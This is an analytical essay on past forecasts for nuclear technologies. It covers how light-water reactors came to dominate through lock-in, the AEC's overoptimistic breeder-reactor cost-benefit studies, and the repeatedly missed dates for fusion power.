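Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that a light-water reactor cannot run on natural uranium. It needs enriched uranium, which is a few per cent uranium-235. The United States had enormous enrichment plants, built to make bombs. Britain and Canada chose moderators that absorb fewer neutrons so they could use natural uranium.

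Britain used graphite and cooled its reactors with carbon dioxide. Its first such station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956 and also made plutonium for weapons. Canada used heavy water, which its scientists had studied during the war. It put the fuel in hundreds of narrow pressure tubes, partly because Canadian industry could not make the large steel vessel that other designs needed. The tubes also let operators replace fuel without shutting the reactor down.

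In 1965 Britain chose an advanced gas-cooled reactor over an American light-water design for its Dungeness B station, expecting cheaper electricity. The station did not generate any electricity until 1983. Britain's next new design was a pressurized-water reactor, which started up at Sizewell in 1995. France also began with gas-cooled reactors but switched to an American pressurized-water design around 1970. Canada kept its heavy-water design and exported it to several countries, including South Korea and Argentina. Canadian reactors often ran very reliably, but the Darlington station in Ontario cost about C$14.4 billion, nearly twice the estimate when construction began.

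### Arthur's model of lock-in

W. Brian Arthur, an economist at Stanford, proposed a model of how one technology might take a whole market without being the best. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) presented the first version, and *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) presented the famous one. The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to the next buyer as more people adopt it.

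Suppose that utilities arrive one at a time and choose between reactor designs A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each utility values its favourite design at 10 and the other at 5. Every earlier sale of a design adds 2 to its value, because its builders have learned something. A utility that prefers B therefore compares:

value of A = 5 + 2 × (sales of A so far)

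value of B = 10 + 2 × (sales of B so far)

At first this utility buys B. But if A is three sales ahead, A's extra experience is worth 6, at 2 per sale, which outweighs the natural preference of 5. From then on every utility buys A, and each sale increases A's lead. The same thing happens in reverse if B gets three sales ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online note, gives the general rule that the lead must exceed the preference divided by the gain per sale, which here is 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5.

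The same six utilities, three that prefer A and three that prefer B, can produce opposite results depending on the order in which they arrive. If those that prefer A arrive first, A takes a lead of three and then wins the other three sales as well, for a total of 6–0. If those that prefer B arrive first, B wins 6–0.

If buyers arrive at random, the first three decide the winner one time in four, and the contest takes nine sales on average. If a government buys two of design A before the market opens, A's chance of winning rises from one-half to five-sixths. If it buys three, A is certain to win.

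Arthur counted the order of arrival among "historical small events", his term for anything that an observer's model of the market leaves out. An observer who knew every cost and preference, but not the order, could predict that one design would take the market but not which one. Without increasing returns, the same observer could predict that the two designs would split the market equally. Arthur also found that once the market has locked in to one design, a small subsidy for the other cannot reverse the outcome.

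Lock-in does little harm in this example because A and B are equally good. Arthur's 1989 paper also has one where it does a lot of harm. In that example, all buyers have the same preferences. Design A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with every ten sales, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 with every ten. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone else. After 100 sales A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34. Chance plays no part here, unlike in the first example, so anyone who knew the numbers could have predicted that the design that was worse in the long run would win.

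Arthur argued in the 1983 paper that most sources of electricity eventually become more expensive as their use grows, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out. He therefore expected them to share the market, without lock-in to any one source. Lock-in is more plausible between reactor designs that use the same fuel and sites and serve the same customers.

### Cowan's application to reactors

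Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) applied this theory to reactor designs. It argued that light water reactors dominated the market, even though experts considered other designs better, largely because the Navy had adopted light water early and developed it heavily. By the time the other designs were ready for sale, light water was entrenched.

The Navy's decision was a random event by Arthur's definition, even though it was deliberate. Someone in 1950 comparing the likely cost of electricity from each design would have had no reason to consider the width of a submarine.

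Experience can also help a design without making it cheaper. In Cowan's 1991 model, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. Cautious buyers then prefer the design they know, and nobody learns whether another would have been better. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Civilian Power Reactor Program* (1959) gave familiar designs this kind of advantage. The Commission was still developing nine types of reactor, and it compared them using only technology that had already been demonstrated. It acknowledged that this penalised newer designs, and that its data were sounder for reactors with a record of construction and operation.

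This second mechanism may matter more than the first. Arthur's model assumes that each sale makes the next one more attractive, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in American construction costs. If light-water reactors were locked in, it was more likely because regulators, suppliers and lenders understood them and operators learned to run them more reliably.

### The reply from Liebowitz and Margolis

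The American economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often lock in to inferior technologies. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* argues that Arthur's example works only because nobody in it can plan ahead. If buyers expect 100 sales, they can see that B will be better for everyone. And if a company owns B, it can sell the first units cheaply and recover the money later. In Arthur's example, if 100 buyers each received the value available when they arrived, they would gain 1,750 in total from B and 1,450 from A, so B's owner could afford the larger discounts.

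Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three situations that people call lock-in. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, it turns out badly even though people could have known about a better option and had a practical way to choose it. They count only the third as a market failure.

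Liebowitz and Margolis take their evidence from consumer products. Sony's Betamax video recorder had about a two-year head start in the United States, but VHS overtook it within months because VHS tapes recorded for longer. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) adds that August Dvorak, who invented the Dvorak typewriter keyboard, supervised a Navy study often cited to show that the keyboard was superior. They conclude that claims of harmful lock-in in private markets have no empirical support.

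Reactor manufacturers behaved somewhat as this argument predicts. General Electric and Westinghouse took losses on their turnkey plants to establish their designs. Gulf General Atomic then won several orders for large gas-cooled reactors in the early 1970s, so light water's lead did not stop utilities from ordering another design. Those orders fell through in the mid-1970s, when utilities were also cancelling light-water reactors. The company's one sizeable plant, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, ran poorly and closed in 1989.

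But the early reactor designs did not compete in a private market. The Navy chose light water, the Commission paid for much of its development, and no company could have made money by persuading Rickover to choose a design better suited to power stations. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that less is known about lock-in outside markets, so their evidence does not refute Cowan.

A different weakness of Cowan's argument is that nobody has shown that another reactor would have been cheaper. The sodium-graphite and homogeneous designs failed early, but each was tried only a few times. Gas-cooled reactors had a long trial in Britain and did badly. Heavy-water reactors had the best record of the rivals, but that record doesn't prove they would have been cheaper than light-water reactors. The evidence for Cowan's explanation of how light water got ahead is much stronger than the evidence that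 the world chose the wrong reactor. The choice would be hard to call an avoidable mistake by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, because nobody in 1960 had reliable costs for the alternatives.

### What the new projects add

Several companies and governments are trying the rival designs again. China's high-temperature gas-cooled plant at Shidao Bay, which uses two small reactors to drive a single turbine, entered commercial operation in December 2023, eleven years after construction began. The plant shows that the design can supply a grid, but it is weak evidence of what a tenth such plant would cost.

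Molten-salt reactors are at an earlier stage. Some dissolve the fuel in hot liquid salt, an idea Oak Ridge pursued after its work on homogeneous reactors. In November 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that its small experimental reactor in the Gobi Desert had turned thorium into uranium fuel. In the United States, Kairos Power began pouring safety-related concrete in May 2025 for Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee that uses molten salt to cool solid fuel. Like the Chinese reactor, Hermes is not designed to generate electricity.

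TerraPower, a company that Bill Gates co-founded, is building a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its safety review in December 2025 and authorised construction in March 2026. Licensing was one of the advantages of light-water reactors, and TerraPower has now made progress on it, but the company does not expect to finish the plant until about 2030. Even then, it will have the cost of only one plant, its first, to compare with the costs of several hundred completed light-water reactors.

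## Breeder reactors: the expected successor

Many of the people who promoted light-water reactors in the 1960s expected breeders to replace them before the end of the century, and governments spent tens of billions of dollars on that expectation. In its most probable case, the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program* (WASH-1126, 1969) projected that American utilities would complete about 500 large breeders by the end of 1999, but they completed none.

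### How a reactor makes more fuel than it uses

When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which usually decays into neptunium-239 within a couple of hours and then into plutonium-239 over the next several days, according to the IAEA's *Status of Fast Reactor Research and Technology Development*.

A reactor can make more plutonium than it uses only if it has enough spare neutrons. A plutonium-239 nucleus that absorbs a fast neutron releases about 2.4 new ones on average, allowing for the times when it fails to split. One of these has to split another plutonium nucleus to keep the reaction going, and one has to be absorbed by uranium-238 to replace the plutonium just used. The other 0.4 can make extra fuel, minus whatever escapes or is absorbed by the steel and coolant. With slow neutrons the yield is only about 2.1, and losses use up the surplus, so designers of plutonium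 breeders leave out the moderator, which would slow the neutrons. They also surround the core with a "blanket" of uranium-238 to catch escaping neutrons.

Engineers describe a breeder's fuel production with two numbers. The breeding ratio is the amount of fissile fuel (fuel that can sustain a chain reaction) the reactor makes divided by the amount it consumes. The doubling time is how long the reactor takes to produce enough surplus fuel to start a second reactor like itself.

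In *Economic Strategy for Developing Nuclear Breeder Reactors* (1968), the economist Paul MacAvoy analysed a General Electric design for a 1,000-megawatt breeder. It would start with 2,357 kilograms of fissile plutonium and gain 191 kilograms, or 8.1%, a year. If it consumes 800 kilograms a year, which is about right for its size, it must make 991, giving a breeding ratio of 1.24 (991 ÷ 800). If the owner stores the surplus, there is enough to start a second reactor after 12.3 years (2,357 ÷ 191). If the surplus goes straight into other breeders, the gain compounds and the doubling time is about nine years.

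In 1967 the Commission gave eight to ten years as the potential doubling time. American electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, so in theory a fleet of breeders could grow as fast as demand using its own plutonium. But used fuel has to cool and go through a chemical plant before its plutonium can be reused. If the plutonium outside the reactor equals half the amount inside, a surplus of 191 kilograms increases the total by only 5.4% a year, and doubling takes about 13 years.

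Breeder reactors had moved beyond theory by the early 1950s. On 20 December 1951, Experimental Breeder Reactor I in Idaho produced the first useful electricity from an American reactor, lighting four light bulbs six years before the Shippingport nuclear plant started up.

### Why breeders looked inevitable

*It's time to give up on breeder reactors* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea of the breeder to scientists in the wartime bomb programme, who feared that the world had too little uranium-235 for large-scale nuclear power. In 1945 the physicist Enrico Fermi said that the first country to develop a breeder "will have a great competitive advantage in atomic energy".

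Forecasters expected electricity use to double every decade and reactors to supply a growing share of it. Light-water reactors use less than 1% of the energy in natural uranium, so they would exhaust the cheap ore within a few decades and the price would climb. A breeder can use more than half of the energy, so the price of ore would hardly affect the cost of its power. On this reasoning, the breeder had to become the cheaper reactor eventually.

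The last step holds only if the breeder saves more on uranium than any extra cost of building it. Economists at the Cowles Commission had already pointed out in the 1940s that uranium was a small part of the cost of atomic electricity. If so, its price would have to rise a great deal before it affected which reactor was cheaper.

Kennedy took "the great increase in power needs" for granted in the letter that commissioned the 1962 report on nuclear power. Glenn Seaborg of the Atomic Energy Commission replied that the Commission had probably concentrated on short-term objectives for too long. He thought that only breeders would "really solve the problem of adequate energy supply for future generations". He described them as some years away and recommended improved reactors of other types in the meantime. His forecast was cautious, since he did not commit to a year, a price or a number of plants.

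For a few years the Commission saw no great urgency in developing breeders, because known uranium deposits looked sufficient. Then utilities ordered dozens of light-water reactors, which would need a lot of uranium and produce plutonium that breeders could use. This strengthened the case for replacing light-water reactors with breeders. In 1967 the Commission made the sodium-cooled breeder its highest-priority civilian reactor. The year before, a government study had advised it to develop more than one type of breeder, in case the first failed.

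### The 1969 cost-benefit study

The US Atomic Energy Commission used a computer model to find the cheapest set of power plants that would meet American demand from 1970 to 2020. Its analysts ran the model with and without breeders for each of 36 cases and counted the difference in total cost as the breeder's benefit. The table compares the assumptions of the case they thought most probable with what happened.

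| | Assumption or result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand in 2000 | 8,000 TWh, excluding hydroelectric plants, plants for peak hours and those built before 1970 | About 3,800 TWh from all plants |
| Price of uranium oxide | $7.25 a pound, rising in steps towards $50 as miners used up the cheaper ore | Above $40 in the late 1970s, but about $8 in 2000, or less than $2 in 1970 dollars |
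| Cost of breeder electricity in 1990 | 4.1 mills (0.41 cents) per kilowatt-hour, including 3.2 mills for construction | No commercial American breeder to compare |
| Discount rate | 7% | The White House budget office told agencies to use 10% from 1972 |
| First commercial breeder | 1984 | None |
| Breeders of 1,000 megawatts completed by 2000 | 502 | None |

Breeders would save $207 billion over the fifty years. Most of the savings would come late, and at a 7% discount rate a dollar saved in 2010 is worth about 7 cents in 1970, so the discounted total was $9.1 billion. Subtracting $2.5 billion for research left a net benefit of $6.6 billion.

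That figure depended heavily on the discount rate. At 5% the net benefit was $19.2 billion, at 10% it was zero, and at 12.5% the programme lost money. The Commission had derived its 7% discount rate from what utilities paid for capital, with bonds at 4.23% and shares at 10%. Bond rates had risen by the time it published. It acknowledged that an up-to-date figure would be 7.92% but kept 7% to avoid delaying the study.

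It also depended on expensive uranium. With the price fixed at $8 a pound, the planned programme would have saved $2.3 billion, slightly less than the research cost. In the Commission's lowest case for electricity demand, the country would use 5,070 TWh in 2000, and the net benefit was $1.5 billion. None of the 36 cases combined the lowest demand with a constant uranium price, although lower demand would mean fewer reactors and less pressure on the price. That combination would have come closest to what happened, though both the demand and the price would still have been too high.

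The construction cost was just as important. The Commission estimated that each 1% increase in the breeder's construction cost would reduce the discounted savings by about 4%, so an increase of roughly a fifth would have eliminated the net benefit. It allowed 3.2 mills for construction, or about $27 per megawatt-hour in today's dollars. Construction of a light-water reactor now comes to about $83 per megawatt-hour, based on the EIA's current cost and 7% interest.

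The Commission expected utilities to go beyond 500 breeders and complete about 2,600 by 2020. It also expected them to complete no light-water reactors in the 1990s. Even in the matching case without breeders, the country would build only 148 light-water reactors over the fifty years, compared with 1,731 gas-cooled ones. In reality it built only one sizeable gas-cooled plant, Fort St. Vrain. So the Commission was wrong about the breeder and also about which reactor would be its main competitor.

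These results came from a model, and the Commission warned that they were only as accurate as its assumptions. But the Commission called this case the most probable and used it to argue for the programme, so it is reasonable to score it as a forecast. It is less clear that the study was impartial, because Milton Shaw, who ran the division that prepared it, had told a conference in 1966 that "the cost-benefits of the extensive R&D program are obvious".

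Three years later, the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Updated (1970) Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program* (1972) more than doubled the estimate of discounted savings, to $21.5 billion, largely because the Commission now expected higher demand and more expensive coal. The estimate rose even though construction costs had gone up by about 50% for nuclear and fossil plants alike, the expected date of the first commercial breeder had slipped from 1984 to 1986, and prospectors had responded to reactor orders by finding more uranium. If the breeder cost 10% more to build than other reactors, the savings fell to $10.6 billion.

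By this time the breeder was national policy. In June 1971 President Nixon called it "our best hope today" for economical clean energy and promised a demonstration plant by 1980. Forecasters outside the Commission expected a slower start. Clement, writing for NASA in 1974, reported a prediction that breeders would become important around 2000.

### The critics of the time

Before the 1969 study appeared, MacAvoy thought the government was choosing a type of breeder based on limited forecasts and a wish to conserve uranium, when it should have asked how much the research would save electricity users. Data on construction costs were scarce, and the available figures were estimates of what manufacturers would charge, which might differ from what the plants cost to build. Utilities had just confused price with cost in this way when buying turnkey reactors. Nobody knew the future prices of equipment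 and fuel, so breeders cooled by sodium, gas or steam might each turn out cheapest, and there was some value in having all three. MacAvoy called the resulting estimates "no more than a first impression of the effects of breeders", a more modest description than any the Commission gave of its own estimates.

By the 1974 budget year, about half of all federal spending on energy research was going to the sodium-cooled breeder. According to *Breeder reactor in the U.S.* (1974), an article in *Technology Review*, the breeder would succeed only if it cost at most $50 per kilowatt more than a light-water reactor and uranium rose above $50 a pound. Each figure would be about $325 in today's money. The article concluded that neither condition was likely.

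The physicist Thomas Cochran made a similar case the same year in a book for Resources for the Future, arguing that the Commission had overestimated electricity demand and underestimated both the supply of uranium and the cost of the breeder. For a few years, rising uranium prices seemed to support the Commission's view, climbing from about $6 a pound in 1973 to more than $40. The price then collapsed because utilities were cancelling reactors and the high price had encouraged miners to develop rich deposits in Canada and Australia.

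The critics mostly took the Commission's own method and asked what would happen if its inputs were less favourable. They did not have a better model of the energy system, but nearly all of the Commission's inputs turned out to be too favourable.

### What governments built

By the mid-1980s almost a dozen countries had breeder programmes. They had built and operated 19 sodium-cooled breeders, ten of which were still running, according to Efimenko, O'Hara and Laue in *World status of fast reactor development*. Many were small test reactors. The larger projects since the 1970s have had very different histories.

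| Project | Size (MW) | Dates and cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinch River, United States | About 350 | Estimate rose from $700 million in 1973 to more than $3 billion | Cancelled in 1983, never built |
| Superphénix, France | 1,200 | First power in 1986; about 60 billion francs, including dismantling | Closed in the late 1990s |
| Monju, Japan | 280 | First power in 1995; more than ¥1 trillion | Closure decided in 2016 |
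| BN-600, Russia | 600 | First power in 1980 | Operating |
| BN-800, Russia | 880 | First power in 2015; roughly 140 billion roubles | Operating |
| Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, India | 500 | Construction began in 2004 for a 2010 start; cost more than doubled from 35 billion rupees | Fuel loading approved in October 2025, with start-up planned for 2026 |
| CFR-600, China | 600 each | Construction of two units began in 2017 and 2020; no published cost | First unit apparently started in 2023; China has disclosed little since |

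Cost and the risk of nuclear proliferation both contributed to Clinch River's end. In 1977 President Carter tried to stop the project because a plutonium economy could help more countries make bombs, but Congress kept it going for another six years. Until then, fast reactors had taken a large share of American civilian nuclear research, as *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, by Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, describes.

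Sodium, which burns in air and reacts with water, caused much of the trouble elsewhere, as it had in the Navy's *Seawolf*. Monju had a sodium leak and fire just over three months after it first supplied the grid, and it hardly ran again. Leaks, other faults and legal disputes kept Superphénix shut for long periods, and over its life it generated less than a tenth of the electricity it could have.

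The Russian plants show that a large sodium-cooled reactor can run for decades, but they are weaker evidence for breeding. BN-600 has mostly run on enriched uranium, and it consumes more fissile material than it makes. BN-800 has used plutonium fuel throughout its core only since 2022. Together the two reactors generate about 10 TWh a year, or 0.03% of the world's electricity.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *History and status of fast breeder reactor programs worldwide* (2010) estimates that six countries spent more than $50 billion on breeders without producing a commercial model. Cochran and colleagues put the total at more than $100 billion. Both figures come from long-standing opponents of breeders, but even the lower one is several times what the Commission expected its own programme to cost.

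### What uranium price would make breeders pay

Supporters say that the time for breeders has not yet come and that nobody has refuted the case for them. The World Nuclear Association has described fast reactors as "poised to become mainstream", which Green quotes and disputes in *The slow death of fast reactors*. Light-water reactors still waste more than 99% of the energy in natural uranium. Most breeders so far have been prototypes, and prototypes of any reactor are expensive. A country with little uranium, such as India, might also accept a higher price for a secure supply.

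This is a fair defence of Seaborg's 1962 position, which had no date attached, but not of a forecast of 500 breeders by 2000. It also leaves open how expensive uranium would have to become, which we can estimate with a rough calculation.

A one-gigawatt light-water reactor uses about 500,000 pounds of uranium oxide a year. At $80 a pound, roughly the price at the end of 2025, that costs $40 million, or $5 per megawatt-hour. A breeder would save all of this if it needed no new uranium and its savings on enrichment covered the extra cost of handling plutonium fuel. This assumption is generous, because plutonium fuel is expensive to make. If investors required a return of 7% a year over 30 years, saving $40 million a year would pay for about $500 per kilowatt of extra construction cost, which is 6% of the EIA's construction cost figure for a light-water reactor.

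A breeder that cost 10% more than a light-water reactor would break even at a uranium price of about $130 a pound. The break-even price rises to about $270 if the breeder costs 20% more, and to about $1,300 if it costs twice as much. Superphénix cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as French light-water reactors of its time.

Uranium has never sold for anything near that price, and a sustained rise would encourage more exploration, as it did in the 1970s. Known deposits would last for more than a century at the current rate of use. If the world tripled its nuclear capacity by 2050, the same deposits would last about 40 years at the higher rate. The scarcity argument would then be worth making again, but a breeder would still have to cost little more to build than the reactor it replaced.

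## Fusion: forecasts of a date

Fusion is the only one of the four technologies that has never supplied electricity, so forecasts about it mostly predict a date. The best-known forecast came from Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme. In August 1955, as president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, he told delegates in Geneva that someone would find a controlled way to release fusion energy within two decades.

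### What Bhabha predicted

An IAEA anniversary booklet (2008) prints the whole passage. Bhabha said nothing in basic science ruled out controlled fusion, but called the technological problems formidable. He added that success would solve the world's energy problem for good, because the fuel would be as plentiful as the heavy hydrogen in the oceans.

Bhabha gave no date, price or quantity for fusion electricity, but journalists and later writers turned his prediction into a forecast of fusion power stations by 1975. The press was already excited about fusion. A few weeks before his prediction, TIME had reported rumours of a fusion reactor and said that some American power companies feared their planned fission plants would be obsolete before they were finished.

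That version was plainly wrong, but what he said is harder to score. By 1975 several laboratories had produced small amounts of fusion in hot plasma. A German group at Jülich reached 100 million degrees in 1971, according to its director, Eduard Hintz. If that counts as a method, Bhabha was right. But just before making his forecast, he had compared fusion with Enrico Fermi's first fission reactor of 1942, which produced almost no power but kept its own reaction going. The nearest equivalent in fusion came in 2021 and 2022, when a laser experiment in California first produced a burn that spread through the fuel and then more energy than the laser had delivered. By that standard, Bhabha was right that fusion was possible, but it came more than 45 years later than he predicted.

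### The cautious forecasts of 1958

Lewis Strauss, who had promised electricity too cheap to meter, called fusion a very long-range prospect in the same month that Bhabha spoke. Most of the research was still secret. By the second Geneva conference, in September 1958, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to publish it, and all three turned out to have the same problem. Their plasmas were unstable and escaped from the magnetic fields meant to hold them.

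ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Britain's Harwell laboratory, passed a large current through deuterium gas, and the current's magnetic field squeezed the resulting plasma. The machine gave off neutrons, as fusing deuterium does. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of Harwell, told the press he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from a thermonuclear reaction, meaning one caused by heat. One British headline read "A sun of our own – and it's made in Britain!"

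The neutrons were real, but *Fifty years in fusion and the way forward* (Jacquinot, 2009) explains that they came from nuclei that violent instabilities had accelerated into parts of the machine, not from a hot plasma. The difference matters because heating a plasma further makes it fuse faster, whereas a few nuclei accelerated by an instability can never produce more energy than the machine uses.

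The leading scientists were more careful in Geneva that September. Peter Thonemann, who led the British research, expected to know within a decade whether fusion could generate electricity at all, and thought it would take another decade to learn whether it could do so economically. Cockcroft agreed. Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet programme, did not want to sound pessimistic but warned against underestimating the difficulties. At a conference in Salzburg three years later, he had little doubt that someone would eventually succeed, but compared researchers to sinners in Purgatory who did not know how long they would have to stay.

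Edward Teller, the American physicist who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, made the best forecast. He thought that controlled fusion was possible but would have no practical importance in the twentieth century. Radiation would damage the materials of a reactor, he argued, and this and other difficulties would probably make the energy too expensive. He was right about the date, and he gave a reason that engineers still take seriously. (The foreword to the IAEA's booklet gets this backwards, crediting Teller with a prediction that fusion would be usable before 2000. The booklet quotes him correctly further on.)

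Hintz, who attended the conference as a young researcher, later explained why so many scientists forecast twenty years. Journalists would not accept "we don't know", so scientists said "20 years or more", a period too long for anyone to predict. He thought giving any number might have been a mistake. If he is right, many scientists gave these dates to avoid making a forecast.

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to collect expert opinion more systematically. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. This stopped a famous or forceful member from dominating the group, but it could not supply knowledge that nobody had. The panel on scientific breakthroughs dated a list of possible developments, and its median date for controlled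 fusion power was in the mid-1980s, again about twenty years away. That forecast was wrong if controlled fusion power means a working power source.

### The triple product

Researchers measure progress towards fusion power with the triple product, which is the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and its energy confinement time. The confinement time is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at Harwell, worked out the condition on which the triple product is based.

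When deuterium and tritium fuse, the neutron escapes, but the helium nucleus stays in the plasma and heats it. The plasma can keep itself hot if this heating at least matches the losses:

n² × R × E ÷ 4 ≥ 3 × n × T ÷ τ

Here n is the density of nuclei, T the temperature and τ the confinement time. E is the energy of each helium nucleus, and R measures how readily the fuel fuses at that temperature. The left side contains n² because every reaction needs two nuclei to meet, so doubling the density quadruples the heating but only doubles the losses. Rearranging, and multiplying both sides by T, gives:

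n × T × τ ≥ 12 × T² ÷ (R × E)

Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, R rises roughly in proportion to T², so the right side hardly changes and a single number can serve as the target. Böhnlein and colleagues put this target at 6 × 10²¹, with temperature in kiloelectronvolts (one is about 11.6 million degrees), density in nuclei per cubic metre and time in seconds. Idealised assumptions give about half that.

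*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) collects published results for dozens of machines. All the machines below except ZETA are tokamaks, ring-shaped devices that combine external magnets with a current through the plasma.

| Machine | Year | Triple product | How far below 6 × 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, Britain | 1957 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 6.7 million times |
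| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 300,000 times |
| PLT, United States | 1976 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1,900 times |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 50 times |
| JET, Europe | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 10 times |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 8 times |
| ITER, international | 2039 (planned) | 7.4 × 10²¹ | Above it |

From T-3 to TFTR, the record rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling every 1.7 years. Someone who extrapolated that trend in 1995 would have expected tokamaks to close the remaining gap in about five years, but by Wurzel and Hsu's count, none has beaten TFTR's record since. (Jacquinot credits the record to Japan's JT-60U, at 1.25 × 10²¹, also in the 1990s.) The next step needed a much larger machine, and no government was prepared to build one alone.

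The triple product is also an imperfect measure, because a longer confinement time can make up for low density but not for a plasma that is too cold. MagLIF, an American experiment that compresses magnetised fuel, has exceeded TFTR's triple product at only about 30 million degrees, a temperature far too low for a useful gain. TFTR set its record partly by running hotter than a power plant would need to.

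The more direct measure is the scientific gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. TFTR reached 0.28, and in 1997 JET reached 0.63, producing 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating. But even Q measures only the plasma's performance. In an earlier edition of their survey, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021), Wurzel and Hsu call Lawson's condition one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercial. A forecaster who was right about the plasma could therefore still have known very little about when a power plant would open.

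### The 1976 plan and the argument about money

Supporters of fusion have a standard explanation for the missed dates, which is that governments never paid for the work. It rests largely on a plan that the US Energy Research and Development Administration published in 1976. Instead of one date for a demonstration power plant, the plan gave a date for each of several levels of spending:

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
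|---|---|
| Maximum effective | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Roughly constant spending | Never |

Congress did not fund any of the first four lines of the plan for long. In 1980 it passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but it did not provide the money. American spending on magnetic fusion fell from a peak of about $470 million in 1984 to about $230 million by 1997, a drop of two-thirds after inflation. It would be unfair to count 1990 or 2005 as a failed forecast, because each date depended on spending that never happened. The last line of the plan is the only one anyone has tested, and it has held up so far.

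Other evidence also suggests that money mattered. Research budgets grew rapidly after the oil crisis of 1973 and paid for TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60. According to Dale Meade, a former deputy director of the Princeton laboratory that ran TFTR, each machine took only about six years to build. The triple product rose quickly while that money lasted. In 2009, Jacquinot still thought that the resources for fusion energy did not match the size of the task.

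But several projects that did get their money also fell short or ran late. TFTR's designers had hoped to reach breakeven, a Q of 1, but the machine achieved less than a third of that. One reason emerged in the early 1980s, after the 1976 plan, when experimenters found that a tokamak's plasma held its heat less well the harder they heated it. Jacquinot recalls that, on this evidence, a tokamak would have to be "embarrassingly large" to produce net energy. A German team soon found a way of running the plasma that recovered much of the loss, but a tokamak that produced net energy would still have to be far bigger than TFTR. With more money, experimenters might have discovered the heat loss sooner, but it would still have occurred.

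Laser fusion is a cleaner test because the American weapons programme paid for the largest machine. In 1972 John Nuckolls of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory predicted that a laser pulse of about one kilojoule could ignite a fuel pellet. Livermore then built a series of bigger lasers, including Nova, which was designed to reach ignition but failed. Its successor, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), was due to make its first ignition attempts in 2010. In December 2022 it first got more energy out of a pellet than the laser put in, using about two megajoules, roughly 2,000 times Nuckolls's figure.

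ITER, the large tokamak that seven partners are building in southern France, is also late. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected it to produce its first plasma in 2016. They now plan to start research in 2034 and reach full operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Some of the delay comes from how they organised the project. Each partner makes many of the parts itself instead of paying for them, and Jacquinot noted in 2009 that many people doubted this arrangement could work.

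Limited funding therefore explains part of the delay. A better-funded programme would probably have built something like ITER decades ago, and might have run several designs in parallel. There is much less reason to think it would have delivered a demonstration plant by 1990, and building one would not have settled whether fusion could compete on cost.

### Is fusion always thirty years away?

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away. They searched publications from 1985 to 2022 for statements about how long fusion would take and found 45 that gave a number. They fitted one curve to the estimates for a demonstration plant, the first to send fusion power to the grid, and another to the estimates for a commercial plant. The table shows their results for the demonstration plant and the date each result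 implies.

| Year | Expected wait (years) | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| About 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| About 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| About 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating. The implied dates suggest a more modest conclusion. The expected date slipped by about 19 years in the first decade and by ten in the second, then stayed the same from 2012 to 2022. Fusion got ten years closer in that last decade only because time passed without the forecast slipping again, but that is still an improvement. The first two decades came just after JET and TFTR had set their records, so the expected date for fusion power receded even though the physics had advanced.

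The data are too weak to support much more than this. At least ten of the 26 estimates for a commercial plant are versions of the joke, including one from an author who quoted it to dispel it. Takeda and colleagues count these because they assume that anyone who repeats a number roughly agrees with it, but that assumption is doubtful when the number is part of a joke. One of the 2020 estimates for a demonstration plant is a date for the first burning plasma, which would not generate any electricity. Several of the most recent estimates repeat the targets of private companies, so part of the recent optimism comes from businesses that were raising money.

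The four waits are also points on a fitted curve, not averages of the estimates made in those years. Only one of the demonstration estimates, 10 or 20 years in a 1989 report, is from before 2000, so the figure for 1992 depends heavily on that report.

The statistics are mixed. The straight-line fits, which assume a steady change, show the wait shortening by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one, but neither trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17). One sentence in the article swaps these two slopes, though its table and the next sentence give them correctly. The curves, which let the wait rise and then fall, fit significantly better than chance (p = 0.017 and 0.004). But a low p-value does not correct for the choice of data, and a fit to estimates taken from jokes still mostly measures how people talk about fusion.

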